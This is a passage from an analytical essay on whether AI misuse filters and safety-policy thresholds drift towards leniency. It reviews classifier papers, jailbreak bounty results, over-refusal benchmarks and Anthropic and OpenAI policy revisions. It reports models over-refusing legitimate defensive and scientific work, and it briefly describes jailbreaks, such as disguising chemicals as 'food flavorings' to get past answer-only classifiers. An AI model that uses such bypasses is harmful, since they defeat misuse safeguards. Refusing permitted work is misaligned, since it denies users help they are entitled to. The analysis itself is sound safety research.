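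Cyberattacks should provide faster feedback, since victims often notice them and specialists examine the traces. If companies revise filters in response to visible harm, they should tighten cybersecurity filters more readily than biology filters. Anthropic's tightening of Fable 5's filters in June 2026 is one case to check against this prediction.

For the rarest disasters, even perfect tracing would not bring feedback in time, because the first clear signal would be the catastrophe itself. Suppose loosening a filter raises the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 2%. The chance of going ten years without one would be 95% under the strict filter and 82% under the loose one. A company that had quadrupled the risk would still most likely go a decade without a catastrophe, and that would be only weak evidence that it had chosen well.

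Fear of a disaster can tighten a criterion before one happens. Anthropic blocked biology queries at the launch of Fable 5 because of its own tests, not because of an attack. But a launch decision is made once, while complaints about it arrive every day, and nothing short of an attack would later renew the fear as strongly.

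## The view that fewer false positives mean a better detector

Complaints about false positives need not make a filter more lenient if engineers can respond by building a better detector, which helps users without making anyone less safe. People who hold this view often add that blocking too much is also harmful, because it denies help to doctors and people defending computer networks and may push users towards models with no filter.

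A falling false-positive rate is equally consistent with this view and with the argument about one-sided complaints. In the running example, the classifier flags 6.7% of harmless requests and misses 6.7% of harmful ones. If the next version flags only 0.62% of harmless requests, any of the changes in the last three rows of the table could have produced that figure.

| Version | d′ | Criterion | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
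|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Looser criterion, same detector | 3 | 2.5 | 0.62% | 31% |
| Some of each | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.62% | 16% |
| Better detector | 4 | 2.5 | 0.62% | 6.7% |

Even the last row involves a choice. If the base rate and how bad each error is have not changed, the best criterion for the better detector is 2.0, which would bring both error rates down to 2.3%. A company that keeps misses at 6.7% and uses the whole improvement to reduce false positives is treating a miss as being as bad as about 135 false positives, down from about 1,000 before. This isn't loosening, because no more harmful requests get through than before, but all of the benefit has gone to the people who complain.

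### Testing both errors on the same cases

To tell a looser criterion from a better detector, somebody has to run the old and new versions on the same harmful requests and the same harmless ones. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a version flags and F the share of harmless ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a share into a distance along the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(93.3%) is 1.5. The original classifier scores 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The loosened one scores 0.5 + 2.5, which is still 3, and the better detector scores 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.

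The cases must stay the same because an easier set of harmless requests would raise d′ without a change to the detector. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the cases the same by computing the criterion only from requests that have a verdict in both conditions it compares.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the test to refusals by 13 models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Their measure of the criterion starts from the midpoint between the two curves:

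c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A lower c means more refusals. (It can mislead when d′ changes too. Between the first and last rows of the table above, c rises from 0 to 0.5, although the filter misses no more harmful requests.)

How well models told harmful requests from harmless ones (d′) depended mostly on the model, while the instructions mainly changed how readily models refused (the criterion, c). The average c was 0.30 with instructions that stressed refusing and 0.55 with instructions that stressed answering, and every model shifted in that direction. At a typical d′ of about 2.4, that shift would cut false refusals from about 7% to 4% of harmless requests, but it would raise the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse from about 19% to 26%. More detailed instructions made models refuse more but didn't reliably improve d′.

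So a developer who reduces false refusals by rewording the instructions has probably loosened the criterion. The result is less certain for the newest models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three of them on only 28 to 30 requests each, and their automated judge agreed with a human rater on just 72 of 105 answers from those models.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that false positives and false negatives can fall together comes from Anthropic's misuse classifiers. The company writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and uses a language model to generate training examples from it. It then pays outsiders to attack the trained classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

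*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks. None of the 113 reported jailbreaks got useful answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product. The team then widened the list of harmless topics, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds. With the same constitution, the new version refused 1.74% of traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded in a sample of the prompts used against the prototype.

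Changing the threshold alone could not have produced this result. Cutting refusals from 44% to 1.74% that way would require moving the threshold by nearly two standard deviations, which in the running example would raise the miss rate from 7% to 68%. But the comparison favors the new version, because the attackers had designed their prompts to beat the old one.

The team also trained a separate set of classifiers against chemical weapons and tested them on 5,681 jailbreaks that used techniques held out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and by more on questions about chemistry. These figures compare results with and without the classifiers, so they show that the classifiers work but not how their errors changed between versions.

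The team first capped the false-positive rate on several sets of harmless requests, then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps. This rule sets no minimum share of jailbreaks to catch, so a worse detector would have stayed under the caps and missed more jailbreaks. Fixing the false-positive rate does allow a fair comparison between detectors. At the same rate, larger classifiers and those with more training data generally caught more jailbreaks, so they must have been better at telling jailbreaks from harmless requests.

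A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a weakness in the design. One classifier read the user's request, and another read only the model's answer. Attackers had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless without the request. The team replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. It improves detection by using information that was already there, as heart-monitor software does when it uses all seven traces instead of one or two.

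Later versions work in two stages. A check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes doubtful ones to a more accurate classifier, so a false positive at the first stage uses some extra computing time rather than causing a refusal. In the production version, the first stage reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The table shows how each version did against paid attackers. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

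| Version | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the first two versions, and the second stage of the third, to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A stricter criterion is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in jailbreaks. But the classifiers guarded different models, and the team also changed the questions and the bounties for the two-stage version.

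The counts are also small. At the previous generation's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in the production version's 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The combined results for the three newer versions are more convincing, because attackers found 8 serious jailbreaks when about 19 would be expected at the old rate. But skilled attackers outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

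Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the production version's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline is the 0.38% rate from 2025, which came from different classifiers and a sample of 5,000 conversations. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the previous generation, the drop is about a third, and the production version refuses slightly more than the two versions immediately before it. Its rates of false positives and false negatives are still both lower than the previous generation's.

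Their cleanest comparison used about 7,000 saved exchanges from attackers whose work the team had kept out of training. Every classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The check on internal activations and a small ordinary classifier let fewer attacks through together than either did alone, so the combination discriminates better. However, the activation check alone flagged more harmless scientific requests. Two detectors can therefore have the same false-positive rate for the general public while one flags many more harmless requests from scientists.

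This evidence shows that Anthropic has cut false positives without missing more attacks, but not that false positives usually fall this way. Without a miss rate, nobody outside Anthropic can run the same check on its August 2026 biology update.

### Do newer models discriminate better?

Few studies track both kinds of error from one version of a model to the next. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) computes d′ and c for five generations of Anthropic models, by the paper's count. The task was to find contradictions in long documents, such as a contract that sends all disputes to arbitration in one section and some of them to a court in another. Five AI agents each reviewed part of a document, and the system combined their reviews into one report. The study measured false alarms using versions of the documents without contradictions.

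| Model | Contradictions missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4% | 1.0% | 0.59 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 1.0% | 0.25 | 2.03 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 94.4% | 4.2% | 0.12 | 1.62 |
| Opus 4.7 | 86.2% | 6.2% | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning | 73.8% | 9.4% | 0.66 | 0.96 |

Between the first row and the last, d′ hardly changes while c falls by almost half. The models became more likely to report contradictions, so they missed fewer real ones and reported more that didn't exist. The newest model would seem a much better detector if only misses were counted.

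The trend is less solid than it looks. The five rows cover only four models, since the last row is Opus 4.7 again with more time to reason. Over the last three rows, c falls but d′ also rises. Each false-alarm rate is based on 96 checks. Sonnet 4.5 raised one false alarm, and its d′ would have been 1.00 with none or 0.38 with two. Fukui also decided to compute d′ and c after seeing the results.

More importantly, finding defects in a document is a different task from judging misuse. A reviewer who raises more alarms about a contract isn't refusing anyone's request. The study is a good example of how a change of criterion can look like an improvement, but it provides very little evidence about which way misuse filters drift.

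In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, in sets of three that differed only in the target: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous germ, and one from the most tightly regulated germs or toxins. They scored each model by the share of requests it refused in the last group minus the share it refused in the first. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus on identical requests, so a newer version can be a worse detector. It refused more of the harmless requests and was no better at picking out the riskiest.

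Refusing the riskiest group isn't clearly correct either, since those requests describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse. All three versions of Opus refused every one on every attempt, so this set could not have shown whether the newest version caught more.

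Refusal rates on hostile requests can also mislead, because a drop in refusals is a sign of loosening only if harmful answers increase. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases from four model families and found that the newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer stock refusals. Human raters could still judge an answer harmless if the model engaged with the request safely.

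### Benchmarks that count one kind of error

Researchers have built several benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency of a model to refuse harmless requests. XSTest, the first, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, and OR-Bench (2024) has 80,000. Both also include harmful prompts as a check, but OR-Bench has only 600, and the over-refusal score ignores them. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score, so tuning a model on that score alone would reward loosening it. Weidener and colleagues report that leading companies now compete openly on such figures.

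It can also be unclear what the score measures. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of the hard prompts in OR-Bench, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Raising the filter's threshold could remove most of these blocks and refusals without changing the model.

Newer benchmarks, such as *BioTIER* (2026) for biology, measure both false positives and false negatives. In RefusalBench, neither a high nor a low refusal rate made a model a good detector. Refusal rates on the same requests ranged from under 1% to about 95%, and Grok 4.20, the model that best separated the risk groups, ranked only seventh by overall refusals.

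### What over-blocking costs

The clearest measurements of harm to defenders come from a competition in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests that the students made to AI models. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 43.8% of those about making a system harder to break into and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. When students said they were on the defending team or otherwise authorised, the models refused 21.8% of requests. When the researchers removed those claims from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

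The models date from 2024, and the figures count vague or watered-down answers as refusals. The data also contain no requests from attackers, who might ask the same questions in the same words. If they did, a classifier that uses only the words could not tell the two groups apart, however well trained.

One refusal can stop a scientist's automated project. Weidener and colleagues cite a test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task. The evidence on doctors is weaker. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) cites a medical benchmark, CARES, in which models refused safe medical requests and also complied with harmful ones, but this doesn't show how many patients were worse off.

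These harms are real, and they are a reason to use a looser criterion. Somebody can consistently argue that a filter blocks too much and should let more through, even if that means some extra misses. But people often conclude that the filter has become a better detector, and this argument gives no reason to think so.

The same goes for the worry about unguarded models. Three of the models in RefusalBench refused only one of 75 attempts at the requests that every model should refuse, so blocked users and blocked attackers can both go elsewhere. If nine out of ten blocked attackers could get equally good help elsewhere, a miss would do only a tenth of the damage. The criterion would move as far as it does when staff learn of only one miss in ten, raising the miss rate to 23%, but here the looser setting would be correct.

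The argument that blocked users will switch to another model depends on that model being just as capable. The case for a strict filter is strongest when no unguarded model can give equally good help, and it weakens as unguarded models catch up. Neither Campbell and colleagues nor Weidener and colleagues counted how many blocked users switched.

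## The view that competition and policy matter more than false positives

A developer may weaken its safety rules, even if nobody has complained about false positives, because a rival is about to release a similar model, the required safeguards cost too much, or models have become too capable for the existing tests. People who think these pressures matter most usually point to dangerous-capability evaluations and the safety frameworks behind them, because capability thresholds don't prompt many complaints from blocked users.

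A safety framework sets a threshold for flagging a model and a response for when a model is flagged. A company can loosen the criterion by raising the threshold, or it can keep the criterion and weaken the response, so that a flagged model gets fewer safeguards. Critics who accuse AI companies of weakening their commitments are often referring to weaker responses.

A positive result burdens the developer equally whether it is right or wrong. If a developer revises its threshold to avoid that burden, it will want a higher one even when it believes the positives would be true. A developer responding to false positives should be able to point to harmless models that the old threshold flagged or would have flagged.

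### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2025

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to introducing a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain capability. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined.

One trigger for ASL-3 was a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but doesn't itself require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic explains in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer believed capabilities at that level called for ASL-3.

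The dispute was over whether the old threshold was only a "yellow line", a warning placed well short of the danger. If it was, crossing it should not have required the full safeguards. But a commitment does little to constrain a company that can later reclassify the threshold as a warning.

Anthropic had also changed the autonomy test before it changed the policy. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledges that it replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy, although the ambiguous wording could have required it to update the policy as well. It considered the new tasks a stronger test, but an outsider would need scores for the same model on both sets of tasks to check that.

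Among its other changes, version 2.0 tightened Anthropic's policy by adding a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. But it dropped the sixfold buffer that the old policy had required between current models and a threshold. This probably loosened the criterion, because a buffer is designed to produce false positives, like the safety margin on a misuse filter. Anthropic's stated reason was that it didn't think the science could support a precise number.

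Version 2.0 also replaced fixed tests with a requirement that staff make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. This gave staff more room for judgement, but it also put the burden of proof on them, because a model they could not show to be safely below the threshold would count as a positive.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In May it narrowed its security requirements so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the biological threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make possible. The change took effect on May 14, eight days before Anthropic released the first model that required ASL-3.

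### A possible false positive that Anthropic accepted

That model, Claude Opus 4, is nonetheless good evidence against a steady drift towards leniency. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, including misuse classifiers, and accepted that they might be unnecessary.

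Anthropic took a less burdensome precaution with AI research. By February 2026, it was finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of the company's two AI research thresholds, and said this required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

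Cost seems to explain why Anthropic responded to ambiguous evidence by adding safeguards at ASL-3 but rewriting the rules for higher levels. When it announced version 3.0 later that month, Anthropic described ASL-3 as feasible at a reasonable cost. It thought that one company alone might be unable to put the safeguards for higher levels in place, and cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that the strictest security standard is "currently not possible".

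### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a pledge to pause. Version 2.2 (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language.

Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also complained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Another complaint was that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first.

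The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic promises to delay its own model until it can match or exceed their safeguards.

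In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had weakened its commitment to add stronger safeguards later but had not lowered any already in place. For instance, security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation to the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts from a lower level, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

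The old pledge was also less firm than it looked. Williams and Freund traced an escape clause to 2023, when Anthropic reserved the right to relax its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the clause to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

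Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding, and that other companies might now use the change as an excuse to weaken their own pledges. Williams and Freund share some of these worries. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a report that admits to high risk and then justifies a release will not get the same reaction. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Still, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

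They also report one of Anthropic's justifications, that the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed because doing so could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. A weaker response could therefore lead to a stricter criterion, because a less harmful false positive lowers β in the formula for the best criterion, which means a developer should flag on weaker evidence.

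### A threshold that kept moving

The threshold for AI research gives a partial test of that idea, because Anthropic revised it repeatedly and then declared it crossed.

| Date | What Anthropic decided about the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added it, for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it into a lower threshold (fully automating entry-level research work) and a higher one (dramatic acceleration) |
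| February 2026 | Dropped the lower threshold and kept one based on fitting two years of progress into one |
| April 2026 | Clarified that the pace of progress has to double, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Ruled out cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes |
| November 2026 | Determined that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build |

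Dropping the lower threshold is the clearest loosening of a criterion in Anthropic's record. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher would have triggered the old policy but might not trigger the new one. Version 3.0 came only two weeks after the company described how hard it had become to rule out that a model had crossed that threshold. A complete rewrite must have taken longer than two weeks to prepare, so the timing doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 prompted the change.

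The July change also narrowed the threshold. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its previous pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed. The company reasons that progress might just continue at that pace, while the threshold is meant to detect a runaway acceleration.

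Doubling the pace is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain in a normal year, so doubling the pace would produce two such gains in a year, or 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used figures from Anthropic's private August report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times. That would be about a 76-fold gain on the same baseline. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

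On November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy lets the company count expected as well as observed acceleration.

This fits the argument about incentives, since Anthropic declared a positive after making one less burdensome. But the evidence of acceleration had also grown, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose what it knows, so one declaration isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

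Three weeks later, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no security incident had prompted it.

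Competition evidently does not always prevent a company from slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after it announced the pause. The company was also under pressure to slow down, since more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also raise standards, because other companies become more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic for it. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

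### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

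The clause changes the response to a dangerous model rather than the threshold for calling it dangerous. It follows the same reasoning as for misuse filters, where missing a harmful request does less damage if the attacker could get equally good help elsewhere. That reasoning can be correct for a single company deciding alone. But if two developers both follow it and lower their safeguards, neither can reduce the danger much by restoring its own, so each has a reason to wait for the other.

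Other parts of the 2025 revision had little to do with rivals. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this reason unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought the new structure was more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But he objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work.

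When OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's August warning about Astra's cybersecurity capabilities, dates the evaluations to "the past few days" and the company's conclusion to the previous night. OpenAI acted on a possible positive before it had proof, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4, but this time at its highest level of risk.

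OpenAI was rewriting the framework that month, and the new version could be stricter or more lenient. OpenAI does not seem to have published it by early December. If the company raises the critical threshold after a model may have reached it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company learned something about the danger or wanted to avoid the consequences.

### When models outgrow the tests

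A test is saturated when models score so highly that it no longer separates them. Suppose a company gives its models a biology quiz of 100 questions and treats 80 correct answers as a positive result. While models score 30 or 50, the quiz is useful, because a model that doesn't know the basics can't be much help with a weapon. Once every new model scores above 95, the quiz flags all of them. If the remaining differences are mostly chance, d′ between dangerous and harmless new models is close to zero, so moving the criterion to 98, or to any other score, would not separate them.

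The company then has to treat every new model as dangerous or find another way to judge the risk. Anthropic reached this point in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

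Epoch AI, a research group, found in its 2025 review of the biology tests AI companies use that models soon score near the maximum on many of the publicly described ones. These tests mostly measure textbook knowledge. Making a biological weapon also takes practical laboratory skill, which a written test can't measure well.

The company could replace its quiz with a harder test based on laboratory work, again with a pass mark of 80. A model that scored 95 on the quiz might score 40 on the new test, going from positive to negative without having changed. If practical skill is what stops amateurs from making weapons, the old result was a false positive and the new test corrects it. If the main obstacle is the knowledge covered by the quiz, the old result was right and the new one is a false negative. Deciding between these requires knowing how much the model could help a real attacker, which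 is what the test was supposed to measure.

Tests of AI research ability have saturated too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog review of the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests no longer help and that the company is less confident than before in rating the risk as low. A company in this position has to rely more on softer evidence, such as surveys of its own researchers about how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites the organisation's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

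Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their evaluation results, which often look strong, mean that a model is safe. If a company never says what result would have counted as dangerous, outsiders can't tell whether its threshold has changed.

### Whether companies cite false positives

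In its changelog, Anthropic does not attribute any change in a capability threshold to complaints about false positives, and it names no harmless model that a threshold had wrongly flagged. It comes closest in the entry for version 2.0, where it warns that fixed tests may miss new risks or be "overly conservative" compared with the real threshold of concern. Anthropic made two other changes for similar reasons, because it decided that the original autonomy threshold and one reading of the AI research threshold would have flagged cases that did not call for stronger safeguards.

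False positives play a part in Anthropic's reasoning, but as a problem it expects rather than one users have complained about. Anthropic attributed its largest change, the end of the pause pledge, to competition, politics, ambiguity and the difficulty of the safeguards. These are its stated reasons, and a company may find it easier to blame its rivals than to admit that it doesn't want to pay for safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and their reasons for revising them may differ.

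Mowshowitz expects false positives to matter more than the official reasons suggest. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a leading developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to act when a model looks dangerous but falls short of the formal threshold. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since otherwise nobody could risk making them strict, but he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a decision under it is pending.

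Anthropic's AI research threshold is now worth watching. The company declared on November 10 that the threshold had been met, and as of December 2 it still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as the latest.

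## How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their misuse filters in 2026

Companies revise misuse filters more often than capability thresholds, and in 2026 Anthropic described its revisions in unusual detail. For each revision, it matters whether anyone saw the filter's misses, whether the miss rate changed, and what prompted the revision. The table lists the main changes to the filters on Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model for general use.

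| Date | Change | Effect on blocked requests | What Anthropic reported about misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launched with a large safety margin | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of bounty testing |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged | One reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Biology classifier retrained | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | Still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research |
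| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with a revised cybersecurity filter | Fewer blocks on defensive work | Top marks on a set of harmful examples |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's |

The middle column has percentages that a reader can follow over time, but the kind of evidence in the last column changes in almost every row.

### A strict launch

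Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and a crude filter was ready before a precise one. The company doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, but still described the result as stricter than ideal. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Fable's answers. In the launch announcement, before most users had seen a refusal, Anthropic promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could.

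Anthropic tightened its biology filter. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer certain that this was enough. It was worried about well-funded attackers, and its models had become better at laboratory science. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although they had not been trained for the task. Gene therapists need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

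The 5% figure is an average across all users' sessions. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back to the weaker model, the average could still be under 5%, but a biologist would find Fable useless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch but got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Anthropic may have quickly fixed the filter, but one question asked twice is weak evidence.

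Some outsiders accepted the trade. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that anybody annoyed by a fallback to Claude Opus in 5% of cases should compare it with using Opus all the time. He understood why Anthropic put avoiding misses first, but he still wanted the 5% cut to 1% and then 0.1%. In the running example, where the filter flags 6.7% of harmless requests, raising the criterion enough for a similar fiftyfold cut would increase the miss rate from 7% to 50%. To keep misses at 7%, engineers would have to improve d′ from 3 to 4.5.

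Users did force one change within days. Anthropic had deliberately made Fable 5 less helpful for developing advanced AI models, without telling the people affected. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic made the limits visible without changing the criterion. This may still affect later revisions, because users who could not tell that the filter had flagged them had nothing specific to dispute. Telling users about each flag is surely right on other grounds, but it also raises f, the fraction of false positives that come to light, in the formula ln(f/r)/d′, and so adds to the pressure to loosen the filter.

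### The bypass and the export controls

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's filter. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

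Anthropic thought the bypass was minor and said the researchers had reached only the safety margin. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government anyway. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is the clearest tightening in the record because Anthropic reported changes in both missed misuse and false positives. However, the 99% figure covers only that technique, so it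 doesn't show how many other harmful requests get through.

Outside researchers found the miss while looking for a weakness. No victim came forward, and no user complained. Anthropic then opened a reporting programme for security researchers and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Both should raise r, the visibility of misses, at least for bypasses that honest researchers can find.

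The company lost its best product for almost three weeks over a miss that it considered harmless. A developer that expects such treatment will judge a public miss by how the government might respond, and that response could easily do more damage than the miss did to any victim. This would make the filter stricter. But the pressure applies only to misses that the government learns about, and a company could also respond by discouraging outsiders from reporting bypasses, though Anthropic encouraged them to.

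### The safety margin in practice

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity filter should block. It sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block for now |
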